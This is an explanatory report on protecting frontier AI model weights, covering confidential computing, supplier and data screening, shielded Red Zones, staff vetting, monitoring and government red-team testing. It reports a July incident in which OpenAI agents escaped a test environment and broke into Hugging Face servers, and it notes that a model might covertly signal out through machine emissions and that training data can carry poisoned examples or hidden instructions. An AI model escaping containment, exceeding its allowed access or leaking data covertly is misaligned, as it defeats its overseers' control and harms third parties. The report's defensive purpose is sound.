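Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Hardware features known as confidential computing keep administrators and the rest of the machine, including its operating system, from reading the data while it is decrypted. They also provide attestation, in which a chip proves cryptographically what it is and what software it is running before anyone sends it the weights. Without these features, an intruder who took over the host computer might copy the weights from memory.

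Protection now slows models only slightly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on recent Nvidia chips, protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones once engineers have changed the software and settings.

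On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend on a secure area in the computer's main processor, so a flaw there could undo both. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control these functions itself. Chip makers also do not promise protection against physical attacks.

Sources disagree about whether the weights in an accelerator's memory are encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes them as encrypted throughout. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Nvidia's chips control who may read this memory but store the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues' draft is consistent with *CloakLM*, since it calls for tamper protection wherever accelerator memory holds unencrypted data.

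*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that users have to trust the data-centre operator to keep physical attackers away from the hardware. With current chips, the operator needs guards, locked racks and close supervision of anyone who services the machines. A chip that erased its secrets when someone tampered with it would make some of that work unnecessary.

Such features must be in a chip's design before tapeout, when its maker sends the finished design to the factory. When the chips are delivered, testers have to check a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned software. The factory needs protection too, since an attacker who altered the chip there could install a back door that bypasses every other defence. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

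For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Products built on these features are at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from OPAQUE that ties weights to particular machines. The scheme's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips.

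### Suppliers and incoming data

Thiergart argued that there is no time to move the hardware supply chain to the United States, so companies will have to buy parts they can't fully trust, then check them. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that a company rank its suppliers by how critical their products are, write security terms into their contracts and require them to pass those terms on to their own subcontractors. The checks should reach fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers, since the Australian firm that lost F-35 data was four levels down the supply chain.

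Inspectors also have to examine critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, both before use and periodically afterwards. A counterfeit part that they miss ends up inside the shielded room, behind most of the other defences. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

Thiergart and colleagues treat data as another supply that an enemy can tamper with. Everything from outside first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems, where software screens it for poisoned training examples, hidden instructions and other content meant to subvert a model. People review what the software flags or can't decide on. Analysts keep samples of the attacks they find and record which version of the software checked which data, so they can rescreen the data when the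 software improves.

This could require many reviewers. If a company takes in 10 million documents a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces 10,000 false alarms a day. Spending two minutes on each would take about 333 hours, the work of more than 40 people. These figures are illustrative. The draft allows reviewers to check a sample instead, but a sample will miss things.

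More reviewers wouldn't solve the underlying problem. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers, and nobody knows whether reliable detection is achievable. Without screening, a company would be open to even crude poisoning, but doing everything in the draft still can't rule out a careful attack, so the draft also requires spending on detection research.

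### Shielded rooms

All equipment on the isolated network, and every desk with access to it, has to be inside a Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues base Red Zones on the US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous soundproof barrier, and windows are banned unless safety codes require them. Entrances have two interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind someone else.

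The rooms also need shielding to contain the signals that equipment gives off, and power conditioning to keep information from leaking through the power lines. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send messages out. Racks in the weight enclaves therefore get their own shielding, specified at 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion.

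Architects and radio-frequency engineers have to design these protections into a building from the start, because every cable, pipe and air duct is a potential hole in the shield. A company that puts this off may have to do major rebuilding before its data centre can meet the standard. Nobody in a Red Zone, including researchers, may use wireless devices, cameras or video calls.

The room still needs staff after it is built. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is out in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Anyone without the highest internal clearance, including a repair technician, needs an escort at all times while inside.

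A company that only needs to protect against theft of weights and keys could build to fewer requirements than one that also needs to protect against sabotage or keep its insights secret. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much shielding the racks need, whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings, or how to keep shared power and cooling from becoming a way in. Under their inspection rule, the company's security chief would certify the rooms, but they don't know how much that is worth compared with government approval.

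### Simplifying the system

Most of these steps add equipment, procedures and staff, but Thiergart argued in her talk that engineers should look for every way to "radically reduce complexity", because more complex systems have more places to attack.

When a company removes a component, its staff no longer have to review it, update it, monitor it or trace it to its supplier, which saves work every year. Weight enclaves apply this principle on a small scale, and Thiergart wanted to extend it to all the software and hardware used to train a model.

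Nobody seems to know yet what such a stack would look like. Thiergart called it an open research problem, though she thought the work had to be done within one to two years and that the field was already about three years late. Designing it would take people who understand both large-scale training and state attackers, and companies also need those people to protect their current systems. A stripped-down stack would also be hard to keep simple, since companies would have to either delay adopting each new chip or training method or accept some added complexity.

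AI companies probably can't use some of the simplifications that governments rely on. Putting the engineers and the data centre on one remote site would remove most of the links between sites, but Thiergart doubted that the engineers would move to the desert. She also thought that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much. Companies are therefore likely to keep offices in several cities, each with its own Red Zone, encryption devices and guards.

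A company that is short of staff benefits most from simplifying a system before its security review. Reviewers then have less software to examine and don't spend months on code that engineers later remove.

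## Vetting and monitoring people with access

A shielded room keeps out strangers, but not the people who work there. Some of them can copy the weights, turn off an alarm or sign a program that leaks data. A foreign intelligence service may try to bribe or threaten them, or get its own people hired. The company therefore has to vet people before giving them access and monitor them for as long as they have it.

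### Five levels of trust

Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a company gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5. The level depends on how much access the job gives to protected models and to the systems that secure them, so the rules cover security staff as well as researchers. The company reviews each job's level once a year and whenever the job's duties change significantly.

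| Level | Access | Checks | Obligations added at this level | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company systems | Disclosure packet; rescreening every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-2 | More sensitive than SenL-1 | Disclosure packet | None | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive than SenL-2 | Disclosure packet | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Closer than SenL-2 |
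| SenL-4 | Highly sensitive, but only with an escort in Red Zones | Disclosure packet; interviews with the employee and references | Giving notice of travel; accepting that some actions need two people | Closer than SenL-3 |
| SenL-5 | Custody of the weights; Red Zones without an escort | Same as SenL-4; rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company | Intensive monitoring of their work in compartmented systems |

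Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact boundaries between the levels to a separate framework document. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on export controls, suggests where they might fall. Most employees would need only basic checks. People who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would be checked more closely. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the most rigorous scrutiny.

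The disclosure packet, called a "Private SF-86", is modeled on the questionnaire that the US government gives to applicants for national security positions. Everyone fills it in, even at SenL-1, and the company checks the answers against sources a private employer may lawfully use. At the top two levels, interviewers also talk to the employee and references about the employee's character and reliability.

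Thiergart and colleagues call for rescreening people at least every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. They also call for it when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring turns up a problem. Both intervals are longer than the six months RAND asks for at SL3, so their approach relies more on what the company can observe between screenings.

The reporting duties help the security team see patterns that no single employee could. A researcher who chats with a friendly stranger at a conference has little reason to be suspicious, but if three researchers report the same stranger, counterintelligence staff have grounds to investigate.

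### Two people at a time

Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone below SenL-5 must have an escort who holds SenL-5, and the company must log everything the visitor does.

A related rule, dual authorisation, requires two people to approve any command that carries out a critical operation on the weights or their keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. Engineers can enforce the rule by splitting a key so that neither half works alone. The US government's catalogue of security controls, which the draft builds on, suggests that companies rotate these duties so that conspirators can't count on being paired. It also warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous in an emergency.

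Nevo's illustrative figures for 50 employees show how much requiring a second person helps. The chance that at least one employee is willing to leak the weights is about 64 per cent, but the chance that at least two are willing is only about 26 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other and get onto the same shift. The advantage shrinks if the same foreign intelligence service recruits both, because it could introduce them.

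Under a two-person rule, the second person also has to understand what the first is doing. A guard who watches an engineer type can't tell a repair from a theft, so the rule takes two experts' time.

The Red Zone rule could affect far more people than the custodians of the weights. Every desk with access to the isolated network is inside a Red Zone, so a researcher below SenL-5 would need an escort all day. Taken literally, the draft would require a company to put most of its researchers through its strictest vetting or provide a great many escorts. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the screening rule, refers to people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, which are much smaller than Red Zones. The Task Force may be narrowing the requirement, but the new wording doesn't make clear who may sit at an ordinary desk.

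### Putting the signals together

An insider-threat programme combines what different departments know. Human resources might know that an engineer is in a bitter dispute with a manager. The network team might see the same engineer download unfamiliar files at night, while the guards notice visits to a room the engineer has no reason to enter. Each fact has many innocent explanations, but together they justify talking to the engineer and perhaps temporarily suspending their access.

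Thiergart and colleagues want information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and legal teams to work together on vetting and monitoring. The government catalogue cites "compelling evidence" that conflicts with coworkers and long-running discontent precede some insider crimes.

However, most discontented employees never steal anything. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 employees are thieves, and a warning sign flags 90 per cent of thieves and 5 per cent of everyone else. About 100 of the 102 or so people flagged would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but insider thieves are rare enough that even a good warning sign will mostly flag innocent people. Investigators must be able to clear someone quickly and quietly, or the programme will itself create resentment.

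### What private checks miss

Ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. These checks can't show whether someone is open to blackmail over money, has troubling contacts with a foreign intelligence service, or would give in to threats. Government investigators look into finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, patterns of mental health treatment and social media, and may use a polygraph.

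A Private SF-86 covers some of this gap with more questions. But a planted employee will lie, and an employer has no intelligence files to check the answers against. Lying to an employer also usually risks only the job, not the legal penalties that can follow from lying on a government form.

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes the government's procedure in six steps. An agency or an approved contractor sponsors the applicant, who fills in a questionnaire and, if required, gives fingerprints. After an initial screening, some agencies grant interim access. An investigator checks records and may interview the applicant and others, and an official called an adjudicator then decides whether the applicant passes. Anyone who passes enters continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check seven categories of information, including terrorism, foreign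 travel, suspicious financial activity and crime. Continuous vetting is replacing the full reinvestigations conducted every five to ten years.

An AI company can't buy security clearances for its staff. Applicants can't start the process themselves, and they need a government sponsor and a job that requires classified information. A company's weights aren't classified just because they're valuable. *Frequently Asked Questions about the Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Process*, an archived official guide, adds that the Defense Department issues contractor clearances to US citizens.

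The SL5 Task Force is developing two paths. A formal government partnership would give the strongest assurance, but the government has to agree to it and may need new legal powers. Companies could instead adopt the SenL framework on their own, though it would work much better if the government shared information. Gekker and colleagues suggest a middle option in which the government would run selected checks, such as one for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

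The in-between option has some official support. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways US agencies may help AI companies secure their most advanced models. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. Employees who lost their jobs over such a recommendation might never learn why, so they would need an independent way to appeal.

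Neither path can reliably find someone who turns against the company after passing the checks and leaves no trace in any database. Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied the documents he leaked. Even with the best vetting, the company needs two-person rules and monitoring.

### The nuclear precedent

For decades, plant operators and the federal government have shared the work of vetting workers at US nuclear power plants. Private companies run most of the plants, and their workers generally don't need security clearances. But federal rules require the operator to check the identity, employment, credit, criminal history and reputation of anyone who will have unescorted access to protected areas. These workers also take a psychological assessment, and supervisors and colleagues watch for worrying behaviour afterwards. The operator decides whom to admit, but federal law lets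 it check fingerprints against the FBI's criminal records, which an AI company normally can't do.

This shows that private employers can vet people deeply on a large scale when the law requires it and gives them access to government records. It is weaker evidence that the same checks would stop a foreign intelligence service. The nuclear rules aim mainly to keep out people who might sabotage a reactor, while a spy at an AI company may have good credit, no criminal record and a calm temperament.

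Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting if the company adds other safeguards. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, is stricter about its most sensitive material. Under its personnel security directive, only the commission itself may grant temporary access to Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and materials. An AI company could similarly require a senior executive to sign each exception.

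The UK government (2021) described a different division of work, in which the state vets contractors' staff and their employers then look after them, to the standard that applies to vetted civil servants. The people with the intelligence files search for hidden foreign ties, and managers who see the employees observe them day to day. This arrangement might suit AI companies well, although they would still need skilled security officers. Gekker and colleagues expect many of these companies to hire outside firms for that work.

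The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked enhanced government checks tenth among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness, which weighs importance against the effort required and how much others are already doing. They did not rank the checks in the top ten for importance. They seem to have seen better vetting as an improvement that takes relatively little effort, not as the main solution.

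### Who remains after the checks

Vetting reduces the number of people a company can use, including on its security team, even before anyone fails. Some people can't apply, some have to wait, and some don't want to go through vetting.

A citizenship requirement can shrink the pool of candidates far more than the background investigation does. Suppose 200 people have the skills for a company's most sensitive jobs, and half of them are US citizens. A clearance open only to citizens excludes 100 people at the start. If 90% of the remaining candidates agree to the checks and 90% of those pass, ten are lost to refusal and nine to the investigation, which leaves 81. Private vetting without the citizenship rule would leave 162 at the same rates.

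Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that US clearances were too slow for the AI industry. If a researcher waits six months for clearance and leaves three years after joining, the company loses a sixth of that person's time on the work it wanted done. The researcher may also take another job during the wait.

Clearance delays slow hiring even for government employers. In September 2026, roughly 250 prospective employees of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, were waiting for clearance while the agency tried to rebuild after staff cuts the year before (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). More recruiters wouldn't have helped these people start sooner, because CISA had already found them.

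The delay may be shrinking. Officials at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts more than 95 per cent of the government's background investigations, said AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). One official said the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human. That should speed up the paperwork, but investigators will still have to wait for references to return their calls.

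Outsiders cannot easily tell how long clearances really take. The Bureaucracy Times blog post *The Clearance Office's Numbers Are Mostly Wrong* (2026) reports that congressional auditors found 63 per cent of the government's clearance statistics inaccurate or incomplete. One error in the timing figures lasted from 2020 to 2024.

The vetting process itself puts other people off. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience* that confusing rules and poor communication can discourage qualified applicants for government work. Some wrongly believed that student debt or foreign travel would automatically disqualify them. Younger applicants are more likely to have used marijuana and to have foreign-born friends or relatives, and they may find the questions intrusive. One security officer counted 74 yes-or-no questions.

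Walsh and colleagues relied on industry listening sessions, earlier RAND research and only four interviews, so they can't say how many people give up. There is even less evidence about AI researchers. They can often choose among several well-paid jobs, so if only one company monitors its staff closely, its competitors will find it easier to recruit them. A requirement that applied to all leading companies would remove much of that disadvantage.

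### Foreign researchers

The citizenship rule would be especially damaging in AI. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are US citizens, so the figure overstates how many the rule would exclude. Thiergart's informal impression was that non-citizens made up an "extremely high proportion" of technical staff and that companies couldn't replace some of them.

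The case for keeping foreign nationals away from the most sensitive work has some merit. A government can threaten an employee's parents if they live within its reach, and a private employer abroad can't protect them. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For military technical data, US policy is to deny companies licences covering Chinese nationals.

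Such rules can affect an AI company suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at US companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

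Just Security opposes a general nationality ban because it would push skilled people towards competitors, above all China, which recruits actively. Thirty-eight per cent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China. A ban would also do nothing about citizens who take bribes, or about operatives who pass a nationality check with a convincing stolen identity. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs in the United States.

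Just Security's alternative is a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used such plans for decades. They cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. An AI company would have to adapt the plan by logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored in a file.

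Under such a plan, investigators screen people for conduct and ties, including regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, and business or financial links. A Chinese researcher who phones home every week and visits each summer would have several such ties for innocent reasons. Disqualifying everyone with any such tie would come close to a nationality ban. But if reviewers approve family contacts without scrutiny, they may miss the channel a foreign intelligence service is most likely to use. The plan therefore depends on experienced reviewers who can distinguish innocent ties from risky ones.

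The burden of vetting also depends on how many jobs fall under the strictest rules. Just Security acknowledges that some Chinese nationals would still need individual licences and could not do controlled work while they waited. This is tolerable if the weights are kept in a small enclave, because most researchers can work outside it. It would be much harder if every job on the protected network required the top clearance.

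Technology control plans were designed to comply with export law, which is easier than defeating a top-priority intelligence operation. For most jobs, they seem better than excluding people. For custodians of the weights, they also need the two-person rule and, ideally, government intelligence.

### Privacy and lost work

A file of answers about debts, relatives and foreign contacts is valuable to blackmailers, so an employer that collects one should give it the same protection as other sensitive assets and let as few people as possible read it. The employer should also keep the answers from managers who decide on pay and promotion, since people who fear for their careers will disclose less.

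When an employer in California uses an outside firm to investigate a candidate's character, the law requires it to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security proposes a narrow federal exemption for defined sensitive AI jobs. For everyone else, seeing the report helps catch mistakes, such as including the criminal record of someone with the same name.

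Compartments limit what a spy can learn, but also what honest colleagues can learn from each other. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive rules can slow research, make a company less attractive to talented people and create single points of failure. If access rules leave only two people who understand a critical system and one resigns, the company depends on the other to keep it running.

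### The OpenAI dismissals

Strict information rules may also make employees afraid to raise safety concerns. This is hard to judge from outside, as the dispute over three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 shows.

It followed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

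On 1 October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report from 9 October, gives both accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

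The three fired employees told NPR that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denied this. According to the Associated Press, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust, but did not give more specific reasons.

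The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that faces foreign spies must act when employees break rules on sensitive information, even if they mean well. But it could also use those rules to get rid of critics, and cite confidentiality when asked for proof. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

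Fear of dismissal can do damage whoever is right in this dispute. The researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement over safety. A security team also depends on openness, because it needs employees to report a strange approach from a foreigner, a colleague's odd behaviour or their own mistakes. Employees who think an awkward disclosure could get them fired may not report any of these.

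Companies can reduce the conflict by writing down in advance what staff may tell an outside evaluator and who can approve exceptions. Before dismissing an employee in a case that involves safety work, a company could have someone outside the employee's chain of command review the evidence. The review takes time, so the company would need to be able to suspend access to the weights immediately, without treating the suspension as a finding of guilt.

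### Signs of a failing programme

Access granted before checks are complete is the easiest failure to detect. In *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, Newhouse (2026) reported that the US airport security agency had failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months after notices that should have disqualified them. An AI company can look for the same problem by comparing its active accounts and badges with its completed checks every day. Provisional access that managers keep extending is an early warning of this problem.

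Unresolved alerts are another bad sign. In 2026, government contractors complained about how officials handled alerts from continuous vetting and asked for figures (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). A company should know how long it takes to get from an alert to a decision, and from a decision to a cancelled badge. If either interval keeps growing, the company is receiving alerts faster than its staff can act on them.

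Workarounds are harder to detect. Researchers may move sensitive work to an unprotected laptop because an escort is never free, or a custodian may approve a colleague's requests without reading them. Security staff can find some of this in logs, for example when approvals consistently arrive within a few seconds. Exemptions for star researchers deserve particular attention because managers are reluctant to annoy them, and they often have the access that a foreign intelligence service most wants.

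A reporting system that receives no reports may be failing. If a company requires 300 employees to report foreign contacts, and they attend international conferences but file no reports for a year, they have probably stopped reporting. They may have forgotten the rule or be afraid of the consequences of following it.

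## Running and testing the defences, and how many people that takes

Vetted custodians, shielded rooms and signed code protect a model only while people keep them working. Staff have to read logs, respond to alarms, install updates, review code and data, and stand guard. Someone also has to test the defences as a whole from time to time by attacking them. Much of this work continues day and night, so it needs more people than a list of tasks suggests.

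### Watching and investigating

At SL2, RAND wants every sensitive interaction recorded in a log that people can add to but not edit. At SL3, staff also read samples of the traffic to and from the weights, while software checks for oddities such as a jump in volume or long stretches of output that no human could read. Staff regularly compare the software on these machines with a protected master copy, because a mismatch may mean tampering. At SL4, the logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder can't erase them.

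An analyst has to find out what caused each alert, then either add the behaviour to the list of known, legitimate ones or treat it as a breach. The number of analysts needed therefore depends on how much unusual but harmless activity there is on the network. This is one reason RAND recommends stripped-down devices, such as Chromebooks, for anyone with sensitive access. These devices do less, so analysts have fewer false alarms to investigate and more time for each alert.

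RAND also suggests honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. No employee has a reason to open the file, so any attempt is suspicious. Many experts think honeypots don't work, but running them takes analysts little time.

Intruders can go unnoticed when monitoring is weak, as a test by the cyber defence agency CISA showed. In early 2023, its testers broke into a large federal organisation without warning the defenders. CISA (2024) describes the exercise, SILENTSHIELD, as a long-term simulation of a state attacker. According to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*, nobody noticed for five months. SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency* adds that the organisation lacked proper log collection and looked mainly for activity it already knew to be bad.

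Five months is longer than the 93 days a thief would need to send a terabyte through a cap of 1 megabit per second. It also gives a rough idea of how alert the defenders were. If they had a 5 per cent chance of noticing the intruders each day, the intruders would have stayed hidden that long in only about one in 2,000 attempts. If the daily chance was 0.1 per cent, they would have stayed hidden that long in 86 per cent of attempts. The lower figure fits the result far better, but one case isn't enough to establish the true figure, and an AI company may watch its network more closely than this organisation did.

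### Patching and reviewing

Software makers publish updates, or patches, to fix known flaws, and attackers study each patch to learn what it fixes. RAND's deadlines tighten with the security level:

| Level | Employees' devices | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two weeks | Up to a month if the update is difficult or risky |
| SL2 | 7 days | 21 days |
| SL3 | 2 days for critical updates | 7 days for critical updates |

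From SL2 upwards, a device that misses the update deadline loses access. The rule also covers firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass as an example of what one missed update can lead to. The attackers got in through media software on an employee's personal computer, using a flaw the maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

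Patching is slower on an isolated network because staff have to bring each update in through a checkpoint, test it and, for machines in a weight enclave, sign it. If an urgent update arrives on a Friday night, someone has to decide whether rushing the test is more dangerous than leaving a known flaw unpatched over the weekend.

Changes to the company's own code also need reviewers. From SL3 onwards, RAND recommends that two people approve any update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the rule. At SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from another before anyone noticed. The delay gives staff time to catch such a change, so someone has to read the proposed changes during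 that period.

Quarantined data needs human reviewers too. They release harmless files and, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, may recognise an attack that the screening software has no rule for.

### Responding to incidents

RAND accepts a one-person security team at SL1. From SL2, a qualified team must be on call at all times, although an outside firm can supply it. Keeping someone on call costs much less than staffing a desk all night, since one person can cover a week from home and most nights will be quiet. This works for investigators and engineers, whose work can usually wait half an hour, but not for the analyst who has to notice the problem first.

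Companies have well-tested routines for ordinary data leaks, but Gekker and colleagues find that existing response plans mostly don't cover stolen or tampered models. If an alert at 3 a.m. suggests that someone has altered a model during training, the responder may need to freeze training, cut off users and go back to an earlier saved version. Each step is expensive, and the alert may be false. If the responder first has to find an executive willing to approve the loss, the intruder has more time.

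Gekker and colleagues therefore want companies to decide in advance who can order such steps, and to rehearse them. The experts they consulted ranked this kind of planning third for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities. A rehearsal can also show how many people a serious incident needs. The same few engineers often understand both the training system and its defences, and they can't investigate the intrusion, rebuild the system and brief executives at once.

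### Guarding the sites

At SL3, anyone walking from a public area to the machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. At SL4, guards and electronic systems must stop even two people acting together from getting in without further approval. RAND's SL5 calls for several armed guards at all times. It also calls for frequent inspections, perhaps weekly, of every device on the isolated network for drill holes, hidden equipment and swapped cables. Senior officials and people with access to sensitive material would also get personal protection.

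The draft standard requires a response to some alarms within 5 minutes, so a security firm on the other side of town would be too far away. The guard at the entrance can't leave to answer an alarm, so each site probably needs at least two guard posts.

### Testing against a state

A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission. It usually lasts days or weeks, and the owner sets limits on it. The owner might forbid the testers to bribe a cleaner, plant malware or touch a system that customers depend on. A foreign intelligence service has no such limits, and may already have someone working inside the company. Passing the test therefore shows only that the company can withstand the kinds of attack it allowed.

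RAND's requirements become more demanding at each level, and each level also includes the tests from those below it:

| Level | Testing added |
|---|---|
| SL2 | An accredited outside firm tests the system before the company treats it as secure |
| SL3 | The company's own staff test continuously; an elite outside team gets the code, the designs and employee credentials |
| SL4 | The outside team has a record against foreign intelligence services; software and people inside the weights' system keep trying to get data out |
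| SL5 | A dedicated team searches for zero-days and other serious flaws |

Testing at SL4 uses software that tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. If it succeeds, the isolation has failed somewhere. Some testers call this blue-dye testing, and it needs few people until it finds a failure.

According to Gekker and colleagues, companies can generally hire teams that realistically imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, often at a high price. They say no commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 operation, which has the equivalent of 1,000 people. Buyers often make these tests even less useful by paying for too small a team, restricting its methods or failing to fix the weaknesses it finds.

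Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The claim about the limits of commercial tests still seems credible, because it also applies to Irregular's own services.

Testers can't hire 1,000 people, but they can start from a position that an attacker with that many would probably reach. Gekker and colleagues propose giving them an employee's credentials, physical access to the building, full knowledge of the design, and the kind of network access a zero-day would provide. Instead of spending two years looking for a flaw in a network card, the testers can assume that a state has one and test the next layer of defence. This saves a great deal of expert time, but it doesn't show how hard it is to reach the starting position.

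From there, the team may run malicious code, deploy malware, deceive employees, try to enter the building, and carry out real or simulated human espionage. It sometimes works without the security team's knowledge, because defenders who expect a test are likely to be more alert. The testing team also has to attack the systems that train and serve models, and check whether hijacking an internal AI tool would speed up an attack. Gekker and colleagues want the rules to state the required effort in person-years of elite expertise, so that a company can't claim it passed after hiring two people for a week.

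A test at this grade also creates work for the defenders. Gekker and colleagues suggest, for example, allowing two weeks to fix an urgent weakness and four weeks for a high-priority one, followed by another attack to check the repair. They also want a plan for weaknesses that the testers noticed but couldn't exploit, because a better-equipped attacker might be able to. Some findings will require a new design, which can't be completed in a few weeks.

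SILENTSHIELD is a useful precedent for how long such testing takes. CISA spent about eight months on it, including three months working with the tested organisation's defenders on what the testers had found. Federal law lets CISA hunt for weaknesses in federal systems without permission from the agencies that run them. It can also work with private organisations at their invitation. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one such test, which a critical infrastructure organisation requested.

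### Quarterly attacks by the government

Intelligence agencies are probably best able to imitate other intelligence agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the US government attack strategically important AI systems every quarter in "live-fire" exercises. The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, would lead them. The agencies would use zero-days, physical intrusion, deception and insider credentials, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

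The quarterly schedule leaves little time for a long, quiet operation. Of the 13 weeks in a quarter, repairs take four and checking them takes perhaps one, which leaves about eight for the attack. The five-month intrusion in SILENTSHIELD wouldn't fit. Either most exercises would start with access given to the testers, or several long operations would have to overlap. If an operation takes eight months and a new one begins every three months, almost three are running at any time, so five companies would need about 13 teams.

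An agency that uses a zero-day in a test also risks losing it, because the defenders may record the attack and identify the flaw. If the agency tells the company how to fix the flaw, it loses a tool for its own spying. Agencies might prefer to simulate their best methods, which would keep those methods secret but make the exercise less realistic.

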